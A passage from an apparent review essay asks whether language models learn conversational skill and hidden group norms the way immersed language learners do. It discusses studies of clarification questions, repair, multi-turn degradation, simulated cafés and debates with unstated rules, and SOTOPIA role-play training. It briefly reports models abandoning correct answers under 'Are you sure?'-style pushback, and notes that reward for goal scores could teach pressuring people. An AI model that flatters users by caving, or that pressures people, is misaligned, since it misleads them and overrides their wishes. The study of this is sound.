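Other results don't fit as neatly. In Lee and Cook's study, ChatGPT's apologies were its shortest and worst replies, so it probably said too little in that task. When Zhao and Hawkins told their models to be brief, the models wrote replies that people liked. The models could apparently write concisely on request, which suggests that their usual length is a habit rather than a limit on their ability. A learner who rambles because they can't think of a better wording couldn't do the same.

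The habit could come from preference training, if raters favour longer replies, but none of these studies tested this. A test would need to give a model the same prompts before and after preference training and compare the lengths of its replies. Ideally, people would answer those prompts too.

### Which predicted mistakes appear

The table compares the two groups on the predictions that written tests can check.

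| Prediction for models | Learners | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at common indirect remarks | Good after enough teaching | Close to people on short written exchanges, weaker on recorded talk | Largely correct |
| Poor at fitting politeness to the relationship | Too formal or too direct | Too much hedging in warm feedback | Partly correct for 2024 models; cause unknown |
| Replies too long | Some say too much | Early ChatGPT wordy, except in apologies | Partly correct; may come from rewards for length |
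| Refusals not softened | Weakest learners blunt | Blunt about harmful requests, softer about everyday ones | Mostly a result of assistant training |

Models therefore share some of the learners' mistakes, but none of these studies shows that learning from text alone caused any of them. The closest match is that models stay distant when people would be warm. Models also see hostility in friendly questions, a mistake that the research on learners gave no reason to expect. Tests of a single reply can't show whether the prediction about softening holds, because it concerned how a refusal unfolds over several turns.

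## Can models manage a conversation as it unfolds?

To turn down dinner face to face, the newcomer has to speak at the right moment, check what the colleague means, clear up misunderstandings and break the bad news gradually. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) cites a survey of 448 papers that found few ways to evaluate how models build shared understanding during an interaction.

### Skills that depend on the other person

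People rarely announce that they have finished speaking, so listeners judge this from grammar, tone and pace. Suppose the colleague says, "We're having some people over on Friday, and we were wondering," and stops to think. A newcomer who answers "I'm afraid I'm busy" has refused the invitation before it was made. But a long silence after the actual question would sound like reluctance.

Grounding can be as simple as checking understanding in a few words. The colleague says dinner is nothing fancy, the newcomer asks, "So jeans are fine?", and the colleague says yes.

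If a misunderstanding occurs, somebody has to repair it. The colleague asks the newcomer to bring something, the newcomer offers wine, and the colleague says, "No, I meant a chair." *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) divides such a sequence into the source of the trouble ("something"), the signal of a problem ("No, I meant") and the solution ("a chair"). Conversation analysts call this third-position repair, because the colleague corrects the misunderstanding only after hearing the newcomer's response. If the newcomer had asked "Something to eat?" before offering anything, that would have been second-position repair.

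Delaying an unwelcome answer also involves both people. The newcomer says "Oh, Friday," hesitates, and mentions that a sister might be staying. The colleague says, "Don't worry, we'll do it again in the spring." The hesitation gave the colleague a chance to withdraw the invitation, so the newcomer never has to refuse. A polished refusal sent as a single message doesn't give the colleague that chance, even if it contains the same words.

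### Asking before answering

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models with people at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, one of English lessons, one of emotional support and one of requests for charity donations. For each message from the teacher, supporter or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 read the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled three kinds of act: requests for clarification, follow-up questions, and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said.

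In one lesson, a student describes being the leader of the class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulates the student and remarks on the responsibility. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of the three acts. The table shows how often each act appeared in the emotional support conversations.

| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Requests for clarification |
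|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to use these acts | 42.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 29.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

GPT-3.5 Instruct, which OpenAI trained by an older method, asked follow-up questions about as often as people did, so learning from text doesn't necessarily produce a model that rarely asks them. When told to ask more, the chat version asked too much, often in the wrong places. Its agreement with people about where to ask follow-up questions still rose from 0.12 to 0.26 (0 is chance), compared with 0.36 between two people. Its requests for clarification matched people's no better than chance.

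To see which stage of training was responsible, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning did not measurably change how well it matched people's use of the three acts, but preference training worsened the match for all three. They also examined versions of Llama 7B preference-trained on human ratings. The acts became 7% or 12% less frequent, depending on the training method, and agreement with people fell by about 40%.

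The paper concludes that preference training reduces these acts, but the results for Llama support this better than those for Mistral. After training, the share of Mistral's messages with follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%, but the share with acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The evidence is clearer that both models became worse at choosing when to use these acts. Mistral's preference data may partly explain this, since 18.4% of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones.

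*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares logs of people chatting with OpenAI models and Bing Chat to conversations in which a person played the assistant. It reports that models ask for clarification a third as often as people do, but the people in that comparison are the users. The people playing the assistant asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, as often as the models did.

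Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to chatbots but only 3% of their messages to human assistants. The two groups had different tasks, so the requests to chatbots may have been less clear. If so, a good assistant would have asked more questions than the human assistants needed to. One misunderstanding also tended to lead to another. In one set of logs, the chance that a user tried to fix a problem in a given message rose from 12% to 30% if they had done so in their previous message.

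The logs also support the prediction that models include too much in their replies. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for human assistants. These chatbots had already been trained as assistants, so rewards for longer replies may have caused this.

The same researchers built a test from 1,740 opening messages, some clear and some that called for a question. Seven models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They handled 96% of the clear messages correctly but only 2% of the others, because they almost never asked anything. The test is somewhat harsh, since it requires a question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", which has a useful direct answer. Llama 3.1 8B could ask questions but needed help identifying when to. It scored 54% when a second model predicted which messages needed a question and prompted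 it to ask.

Newer models also tend to guess what a user means rather than ask. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models on requests with several reasonable meanings. A request about senior employees, for example, might refer to age, rank or joining date. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, answered relevant questions and corrected wrong guesses. Without special instructions, all four models usually tried to answer straight away.

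The researchers then tried different instructions with GPT-5.4 and got these results on general-knowledge questions. The figures for irrelevant questions are weighted so that questions that came late in the conversation count for more.

| Average per conversation | No instructions | Told to ask if unclear | Detailed advice on when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
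| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Length of conversation | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 32% | 25% | 39% |

With the simple instruction, GPT-5.4 stopped guessing too much but began asking too many questions, as GPT-3.5 had. The detailed advice, drawn from an automated review of 600 conversations, worked better, although most of GPT-5.4's conversations still had at least one fault. Some of the judgement it lacked could evidently be put into words.

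Guessing did little harm in this test. The model's final answers were about as accurate without instructions as when it had to ask, and guessing and then being corrected took less than half as long as asking. Guessing would be riskier with the dinner invitation. If a chatbot wrongly assumes that the newcomer never wants to be invited again, and the newcomer sends its draft without noticing, one more message may not put things right.

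### Correcting a misunderstanding

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested repair with 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that did not. The five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 85–98% of the answerable problems. They responded suitably to only 18–45% of the unanswerable ones, for which they should have said that there was no definite answer.

In an estimated 42–70% of their wrong answers to unanswerable problems, the models mentioned what was wrong with the question but answered it anyway. The estimate is rough because it comes from a simple classifier that was right about 75% of the time.

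The researchers then challenged every answer, right or wrong. They asked "Are you sure?", repeated the model's answer and asked the same question, or suggested 36, which was never the right answer to an answerable problem. GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers to answerable problems but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek R1 corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers to these problems but abandoned 31–43% of its right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers. When it had wrongly answered an unanswerable problem, it corrected itself in 34–46% of cases after a neutral question, but in 13% after the user suggested 36.

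A good conversation partner concedes when the other person has a point and otherwise explains the disagreement. None of the five models did both reliably. But the challenges are more like the objections used to test sycophancy than like a correction such as "No, I meant a chair", which tells the listener what the speaker wanted. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT models often failed to properly use that kind of correction too, though those models are now old.

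### Losing track over several turns

Suppose the newcomer asks a chatbot for help declining a dinner. The chatbot drafts a note saying that the newcomer's sister is visiting. The newcomer then adds that the host is a senior colleague, and later that they gave the same excuse last time. The note now needs a new excuse, but the chatbot may keep rewording the old one.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the models got all the pieces in a single list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording involved in splitting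 the instructions wasn't the main cause of the drop.

Because each model attempted every instruction ten times, the researchers could separate what it could do at its best from how consistently it did it. They measured unreliability as

U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

where P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the model's scores on one instruction. A model whose good attempts score 90 and whose bad ones score 40 has an unreliability of 50. Spreading the instruction over several messages lowered P₉₀ by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. The models could often still do the task, but much depended on how the conversation happened to go.

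When an instruction arrived in pieces, models tended to offer a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own mistakes. Repeating all the previous messages in each new one helped a little. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the complete instruction, 59% when it arrived in pieces, and 65% with this repetition. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also finds that models rely too heavily on their earlier replies.

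Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that in a retest by Laban's team, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) found smaller losses on 750 questions that require combining several facts. The ten models they tested could search a collection of documents. Answer quality fell by 11.7% when clues arrived one at a time and each search used all of the user's messages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but lost 5.4 points out of 100 on average. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, so models do not inevitably lose track, although its results varied more from one attempt to the next.

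Part of the loss also came from rewording the questions rather than from the conversation itself. Without documents, rewording lowered the average score by 2.5 points, and spreading the question over several messages lowered it by another 1.5. The models got several attempts at each question in the longer conversations, which may have hidden some of the loss.

These experiments used simulated users, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 afterwards. The follow-up questions may have been harder, so losing track of the conversation may not explain the whole fall.

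All of these tests measured whether models combined information correctly, which a refusal also requires. They are weaker evidence of tact, because a model could remember every detail about the sister and still answer the colleague too bluntly.

### ChatGPT's idea of a family phone call

In *AI, be less 'stereotypical'*, Tantucci and Sparvoli studied something closer to ordinary social talk. They gave ChatGPT transcripts of five phone calls between Chinese parents and their children living abroad, and asked it for an alternative set of conversations.

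In one of the real calls, a mother asks her daughter to write to someone. The daughter laughs and says she has no time. The mother suggests waiting for the holidays, and the father points out that a letter takes ten minutes. The daughter puts them off again, and the mother agrees that it can wait. In one of ChatGPT's calls, a father tells his daughter to relax more, and she promises to try.

ChatGPT was good at making its speakers sound interested in each other. They picked up and adapted each other's words much as the real families did. But its vocabulary was less varied, and the parents it wrote mostly gave advice, such as to keep warm. Promises and offers made up 37 of its 255 turns, compared with 4 of the 1,200 real turns.

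The real calls also contained six requests for clarification and three refusals of a request, while ChatGPT's contained neither. That difference could be due to chance, because at the real families' rate, ChatGPT's 255 turns would include only one or two requests for clarification and probably no more than one refusal. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the surplus of promises.

ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversation, as in Chen, Li and Ye's study, so a live conversation is a better test. Tantucci and Sparvoli mention a 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen in which people chatted with either GPT-4 or a person, and judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. GPT-4 could evidently keep up a convincing chat, but it may have passed as human without having to refuse anything awkward.

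In *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT*, Waring applied conversation analysis to 30 conversations between English learners and ChatGPT and 30 between learners and proficient speakers. ChatGPT was a useful partner in some respects and failed in others. This mixed result is more believable than a uniform one would be, because echoing a partner's words and negotiating a refusal take different skills.

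### Timing, silence and the text box

Some of what models can't do in conversation is due to the chat software. In a text chat, the user ends their turn by pressing Enter. The model can't interrupt at a good moment or hear the user hesitate, and the program normally makes it reply to every message. But the software does let a model ask a question or keep its answer short, so failures to do so come from training.

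| Skill | Does an ordinary text chat allow it? | Would a transcript show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what somebody means | Yes | Yes, but not always why the person needed to ask |
| Correcting a misunderstanding | Yes | Yes |
| Delaying a refusal | Partly: hesitant wording, but no real pause | The wording, and the pauses if the transcriber marked them |
| Interrupting, or saying "mm-hm" while somebody talks | No | Only if the transcriber marked overlapping speech |
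| Staying silent | Usually not | The silence, but rarely the reason for it |

Speech models can remove some of these limits. Full-duplex models listen and talk at the same time, so they can murmur agreement without taking over and stop when somebody interrupts. But they also have to choose when to speak, and an ill-timed "mm-hm" may sound impatient.

Deciding whether to speak is harder in a group because most remarks need no answer from any particular person. If the colleague asks another guest about the journey, the newcomer should usually let that guest reply. A fair test would stop a group conversation at many points and ask the model whether to speak. It would count unwanted interruptions separately from missed openings, since a model that always speaks never misses an opening. Ordinary chatbots have to answer, so we can't use them to test the prediction that models don't know when to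 stay silent.

The prediction about checking understanding is better supported. Models guess in situations where they should ask, and when told to ask, they often choose the wrong moment or the wrong question. Transcripts could probably have taught them much of this skill, since they show what people ask and what happens next, and written advice alone improved GPT-5.4's choices. But Madureira and Schlangen's pilot study suggested that transcripts are a poor guide to when a question is needed. To learn that, a model may need practice, perhaps with training that rewards whole conversations.

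Researchers don't yet know whether models can delay and soften a refusal over several turns. To find out, they could have a person play the colleague, invite the model to dinner, and answer its first excuse by telling it to bring the sister along. The model would need permission to send short or unfinished messages. For comparison, people should also play the newcomer, with the same colleague and the same text box. If the model gave a complete, polished refusal straight away and the people didn't, the text box couldn't be the reason.

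## Can models learn a new group's rules from how its members react?

Suppose people in the newcomer's office decline invitations by leaving a yellow note on the host's desk. Nobody mentions this rule, but colleagues stop saying good morning to anyone who declines by email. The newcomer has to work out the rule from the notes and from who is no longer greeted. The ninth prediction was that a model trained on text would fall back on what is normal elsewhere, or copy colleagues' habits along with the rule. If text is enough, the model should be able to work out the rule.

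Researchers test this with invented, arbitrary rules, because a model could pass a test about a familiar rule, such as queueing at a bus stop, by remembering what it has read. No text contains the rule that customers in a particular café may move only on even-numbered turns, so a model that comes to obey it must have learned it from the customers' actions and reactions. Real groups also enforce many arbitrary rules, as Hadfield points out in her theory of norms. Hadfield worked on both of the main studies, so they share assumptions about what a norm is.

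### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a café as a grid of squares seen from above. A model plays a newcomer who has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Simple programs control the five to nine other people. At each step, the newcomer moves one square or waits. Anyone can break the café's hidden rule, but a red cross then appears on the offender for one step, visible to everybody. The newcomer loses 20 points for breaking the rule and earns 10 for reaching a goal. One of the other people ignores the rule, so the model has breaches to learn from.

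The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step the model sees a picture of the café, chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the rule. The researchers then hold the last guess fixed and test the model in three new episodes in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the rule.

The main measure is joint success:

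Joint = I[Task = 1] × I[Σ ωₜ = 0]

I[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Task is the share of the two goals that the newcomer reaches, and ωₜ is 1 if the newcomer breaks the rule at step t. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the rule. Counting breaches alone would reward a newcomer who never moves. Simple learning programs that the researchers trained from scratch came close to this, waiting on about 55% of their steps.

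The 50 rules fall into four families. The table gives joint success in the café.

| Family | Example of a rule | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 rules) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure (11) | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue bends one step to the left | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
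| Allocation (11) | Each shirt colour has its own exit | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its joint success rose to 90.7%. Its main difficulty was therefore finding the rule rather than following it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly worse in unfamiliar places (51.3% and 40.7%), so they had not just memorised safe routes through the café. But each model went through the learning phase only once per rule, so the differences within a family may be partly luck.

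Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. They also reached fewer than half of their goals, so their scores are weak evidence about whether they can learn norms.

People scored 88.0%, but that counts only the best performance on each rule, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the task at all. They gave 50 participants two rules each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each rule. If every attempt either succeeds or fails, and each person has a 41% chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88). The average participant may therefore have done no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

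### Learning from other people's mistakes

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score every written guess against the true rule to find out what the models learned from. The guesses improved most after a model received a penalty itself, less after another character received one, and hardly at all after others behaved correctly. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. After that, the stronger models kept breaking rules, but their guesses barely improved.

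In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 that nobody could move within six squares of a person from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves without a penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol kept this belief until step 96, when it received a penalty itself.

A single unpunished move should have been enough to refute the belief, because every breach in this café brings a red cross. In ordinary life, a lack of punishment is much weaker evidence that a move is allowed, because strangers usually let a breach pass, at least according to Rai and colleagues' participants. A model that has learned from text to infer little from a lack of punishment would be mistaken in this café, though the lesson holds for most groups. Nobody has tested whether this explains the error.

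The models' notes may also explain part of the difference between their own penalties and other people's. A model could look back at its last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps when it had received a penalty. The notes recorded its own penalties in words, and they recorded where the other characters had stood, but not whether those characters had received a cross. If the model didn't write down somebody else's penalty at once, it could easily lose the information. But the notes can't fully account for the 173 moves, because GPT-5.6 Sol saw each picture as it came and could revise its guess every time.

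This result fits poorly with Leibo and colleagues' conjecture that newcomers adopt a group's norms by observing sanctions. Their theory is about actors who complete patterns, which is a fair description of a language model, but these models learned only a little from watching other characters be penalized.

Most human participants said they had learned by watching others, or equally from watching and from their own penalties, though these are only self-reports. The Americans who wrote *Sie* to their German partners were more like the models, since most of them changed only after a correction.

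Models can also have trouble using what others have found when no norm is involved. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had groups of ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. In some groups, agents could look at what another agent had just chosen and earned. A simple hand-written strategy earned more with this information than without it. The three small open models they tested showed no clear benefit, and one, GPT-OSS-20B, earned about 21% less with the information. Its agents usually copied a better option than they had found themselves, but then the group stopped exploring. This is almost the opposite of the mistake in the café, where models took too little notice of others, so the two probably have different causes.

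### A debate that ignores outsiders

In the café, the red cross shows who broke the rule and when. Wynn and colleagues used a vaguer sanction. In their study, a newcomer joins two other agents to discuss difficult exam questions. If the newcomer's message follows the group's rule, the other two share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise they reply "No response."

The 48 rules concern how agents write. Some require a smiley or a message of fewer than 30 words. Others require made-up words, such as "gramblix" at the start of every message or "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often over the course of 50 questions. It has a good reason to learn the rule, because its answers are more accurate when it can see the others' reasoning.

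In the simplest version, the newcomer could read a record of its last ten debates, including the others' messages, but its accuracy stayed below 30% and it rarely followed the rule. Replacing the usual newcomer with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, hardly helped.

Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the way the group talks.
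- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then applies the description.
- Contrastive compares the group's messages with newcomer messages that the group ignored.
- Theory of Mind also estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strictly they enforce it.

Editing helped a great deal, but the results depended heavily on the model. Averaged over the four designs, messages followed the rule 68.5% of the time when Gemma 4 31B did the editing, and about 35% with Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit, which never states a rule, had the best average at 61.4%, ahead of the design with the most elaborate reasoning.

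Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Messages followed rules that required adding a symbol or phrase 60.8% of the time, but rules about an exact number only 17.2% of the time. Some of these failures probably have little to do with understanding the group, since even a writer who knows the rule must count carefully to use a word exactly twice. It is harder to explain why, with Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time where the rule required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time under an equivalent rule.

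### Telling a rule from a habit

A newcomer can behave correctly and still misunderstand the rule. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue that the same cooperative behaviour can come from imitation, self-interest or shared expectations about what people ought to do. The difference shows when circumstances change. If a popular colleague always writes the yellow notes in green ink, a newcomer who copies the ink as well will fit in only while green ink is available.

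Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual members habits that the group didn't enforce. Under one rule, every message had to include a lightning bolt. Some members also used a star, the word "side" or the made-up word "velmish". The Theory of Mind editor inferred that all four were compulsory. In another debate the rule required a star, but the Contrastive editor instead inferred that every message had to contain "velmish". In general, editors that followed the rule better also copied more of the habits. The two designs that attended to sanctions copied them somewhat less.

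Copying everything is reasonable when doing so has no penalty. A newcomer who includes both the lightning bolt and the star will always get an answer. Direct Edit's instructions to make messages consistent with the group's communication patterns also practically called for this copying.

The researchers therefore made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Children often copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but they copy fewer when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models did not seem to adjust in this way. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. The researchers infer that the editors kept copying habits until too little space remained for the answer. This is plausible, since performance fell furthest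 where models had copied most before, but the fall could have other causes.

Li and colleagues got a more favourable result. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other characters a habit unrelated to the rule, such as always leaving by the same door. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight and never named the habit as the rule.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

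| | Li and colleagues | Wynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano |
| What the newcomer does | Walks to two places | Writes answers to exam questions |
| Sanction | A red cross on one move | No answer to a whole message |
| Who has the habit | Everyone else | Individual members |
| What counts as failure | Breaking the rule or missing a goal | Copying any habit, even if the rule is right |

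An obvious possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the three models in the debates. The sanctions also differ in how much they reveal. A red cross points to one of five possible moves, whereas any word, symbol or feature of the layout could be the reason for "No response." And GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered the eight rules, so the test shows little about what happens when it is unsure.

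The last row of the table may matter most. The models in the café also picked up rules that didn't exist, but this seldom counted against them. When the researchers split Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% had no basis in the real rule. For example, it correctly worked out that a queue bent to the left, but also concluded that people had to leave by a certain route and keep away from certain areas. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules where only one existed. It still had the highest joint success, because someone who obeys a few imaginary rules can usually still reach the door.

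Habits also affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Its performance fell on the two rules that forbade a door. In one of these cases, the other characters habitually paused after every step, and the model took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way, though it didn't mistake the pausing itself for the rule.

The studies therefore agree more than they seem to. Strong models can often find the enforced rule, at least when the sanction is clear, but they are worse at recognising that other behaviour is irrelevant. A participant could test this by leaving out the star, keeping the lightning bolt and seeing whether the others still answer. A model in the debates could have tried this, but nothing in its instructions suggested it.

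### When nobody mentions a rule

The prompts differ as well. In the café, the prompt tells the model that the group follows a norm and asks the model to infer it. In the debates, the newcomer's own instructions never mention a rule. They say that if others won't engage, it "must find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue". A newcomer could reasonably respond to silence by explaining its reasoning more fully, rather than by adding a smiley. Three of the four editors were looking for a rule, which may be one reason they helped so much.

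Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, measured how much a hint helps a model follow a group's unstated norm. They wrote 38 group chats whose members follow such a norm, for example responding to a friend's bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. The model reads the chat and writes the next message. They used only chats in which an ordinary assistant's reply, written without seeing the examples, would break the norm.

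| Model | No hint | Hint that a local norm may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Average of eight models | 33.2% | 46.1% |

The hint accounted for most of the difference between failing and succeeding for the first two models. They could work out the norm from other people's behaviour but usually didn't, or didn't act on it. GPT-5.5 hardly improved with the hint, and one model got worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage, because a version of the same model judged the replies.

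Asking a model about norms can change its behaviour, even when the question gives it no new information. In Muralidharan and colleagues' experiment, agents chose how much of ten units to contribute to a shared pot. When the researchers also asked them each round what others typically gave and what people ought to give, contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model. In the café, the models had to write down a guess about the norm at every step, so those results may overstate how well they would do in a group where nobody asks them about norms.

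Models learned from watching in these chats but hardly did so in the café, perhaps because the chats were short and the model had all the evidence in front of it when it replied. The norms were also about support, apologies and directness, which people write about a lot, so a model only had to recognise which familiar style the group preferred. The hint is a less likely explanation, because the café's prompt contained one too.

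### Rebukes and mockery

LoSoNA stops after one reply, so nobody reacts to a mistake. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) uses a longer group chat in which three or four characters, played by another model, follow a hidden norm and object when the newcomer, the model being tested, breaks it. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, changed its tone or otherwise backed down in 84.3% of the chats where this happened, compared with 79.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.6% to 71.9% for four open models.

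Across the six models, open criticism led to such a repair 80.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for mocking imitation. This fits the eighth prediction, that models would recognise an open rebuke more reliably than a subtle one. It also fits the trouble some models have with irony, since mockery rarely states what the offender did wrong. However, a model can back down without learning the rule. An assistant that apologises whenever somebody sounds annoyed would score well here and might repeat the mistake later.

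The researchers therefore also looked at what happened after a model's first mistake. The more examples of correct behaviour Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen beforehand, the fewer further mistakes they tended to make (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The open models showed no such relationship. This is better evidence of learning from others than the café provided, although the correlations are modest and some norms may have been easier both to notice and to follow.

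Models also kept some of their usual habits regardless of the group. They followed the local norm 99.3% of the time when it called for informal address, but 64.3% of the time when it called for formal address. They were also better at following norms for full answers than for short ones. This supports the part of the ninth prediction about falling back on what is normal elsewhere, though models may be falling back on the style that developers teach assistants rather than the most common style in the training text.

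### How well the comparison with immersed learners holds

The café is a grid of squares and much simpler than an office. Its rules never change, every breach brings an instant penalty, and nobody is offended or forgives anyone. Most of these simplifications should make the task easier, so a model that struggles there would probably struggle with the yellow notes too. But the café also removes things that help people, such as tone of voice, gossip and some idea of why the others care. The chats restore some of these, and the strongest models did fairly well in them. *MoltNet* (2026) provides some evidence from a less artificial setting. It examined MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, where some communities had filled up with posts in a fixed machine-readable format. Half of the 60 other communities that discussed these posts complained about them. So agents do object to each other's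 conduct without a script, but the study did not test whether newcomers learn from the objections.

The findings are also uncertain because both main studies let models look back over only about ten steps or debates, far less than current models can read at once. A full record might help them notice that a supposed rule has 173 exceptions. It would not obviously help with habits, because a longer record would also contain more examples of them. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than half as much as Claude Opus 5 in the café, so one model's results do not reliably predict another's.

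Immersed learners pick up local norms in some of the same ways as models. Tuzi learned from his roommate's rebuke, much as GPT-5.6 Sol dropped its false belief after a penalty. Learners also misread habits. The man who avoided the particle *ne* had decided it was feminine, the kind of unsupported rule Claude Opus 5 kept adding to its list.

These are resemblances between single cases, and nobody has put language learners and models into the same unfamiliar group. The café game comes closest, but its human players were English speakers at a screen, and the results include only the best of them. The players also had only a few minutes' worth of evidence, whereas exchange students have months.

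People learning a group's rules can also ask about them, as one American student in Shanghai did about compliments. These experiments mostly removed that advantage. A model in the café can only walk or wait, and a model in the debates that asks what it did wrong gets "No response." unless its question happens to follow the rule.

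## Does interactive or agentic training close the gaps?

The models in the café and the debates interacted with their groups after training had ended, so they retained what they learned only as long as their notes lasted. Interactive training would change the model itself, making a remark more likely if it was well received and less likely if it caused offence. Agentic training also changes the model, but it rewards completing tasks.

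One way to compare these kinds of training is to check which of Taguchi's four advantages of living abroad each one supplies: observation, practice with feedback, real consequences and variety. Even training that supplied all four could teach the wrong thing, because a model learns whatever raises its reward. So it also matters how developers calculate the reward, and whether the improvement carries over to partners and norms the model has never encountered.

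### Role play between models

A model can practise conversation with another model cheaply and without offending anyone. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) is the best-known environment for this. It gives each of two models a character to play and a private goal. In one task, Sam wants to persuade Mia to join a trip she has already declined once. On each turn, the model playing Sam can speak, gesture, take an action such as showing Mia photos of the scenery, or leave.

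When the conversation ends, a language model scores each character on seven dimensions, including how far the character achieved the goal (from 0 to 10), what happened to the relationship, and whether the character broke any social rules. These scores can conflict. For example, Sam gets his highest goal score by changing Mia's mind, even if he should have accepted her answer. A model that learns from goal scores alone might therefore become better at pressuring people than at recognizing when they want it to stop.

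Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, trained Mistral 7B in this environment using only the goal scores. For each round of training, GPT-4 generated 100 new tasks and rated the resulting conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral in two ways: on successful conversations between two characters played by GPT-4 (behaviour cloning), and on the best of Mistral's own conversations (self-reinforcement).

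The table gives GPT-4's average goal scores for 90 tasks not used in training. In each task, the model being tested talked to GPT-3.5.

| Model | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B before this training | 5.07 |
| After self-reinforcement | 5.83 |
| After behaviour cloning | 7.27 |
| After behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement | 7.62 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 |

Most of the gain came from behaviour cloning, which amounts to learning from written conversations. Self-reinforcement, which is closer to practice, added 0.76 points on its own but only 0.35 after behaviour cloning. Most of this result therefore fits the view that text is enough. However, the GPT-4 conversations used for cloning were much closer to the test than ordinary text is, because they came from the same kind of task and GPT-4 also did the grading.

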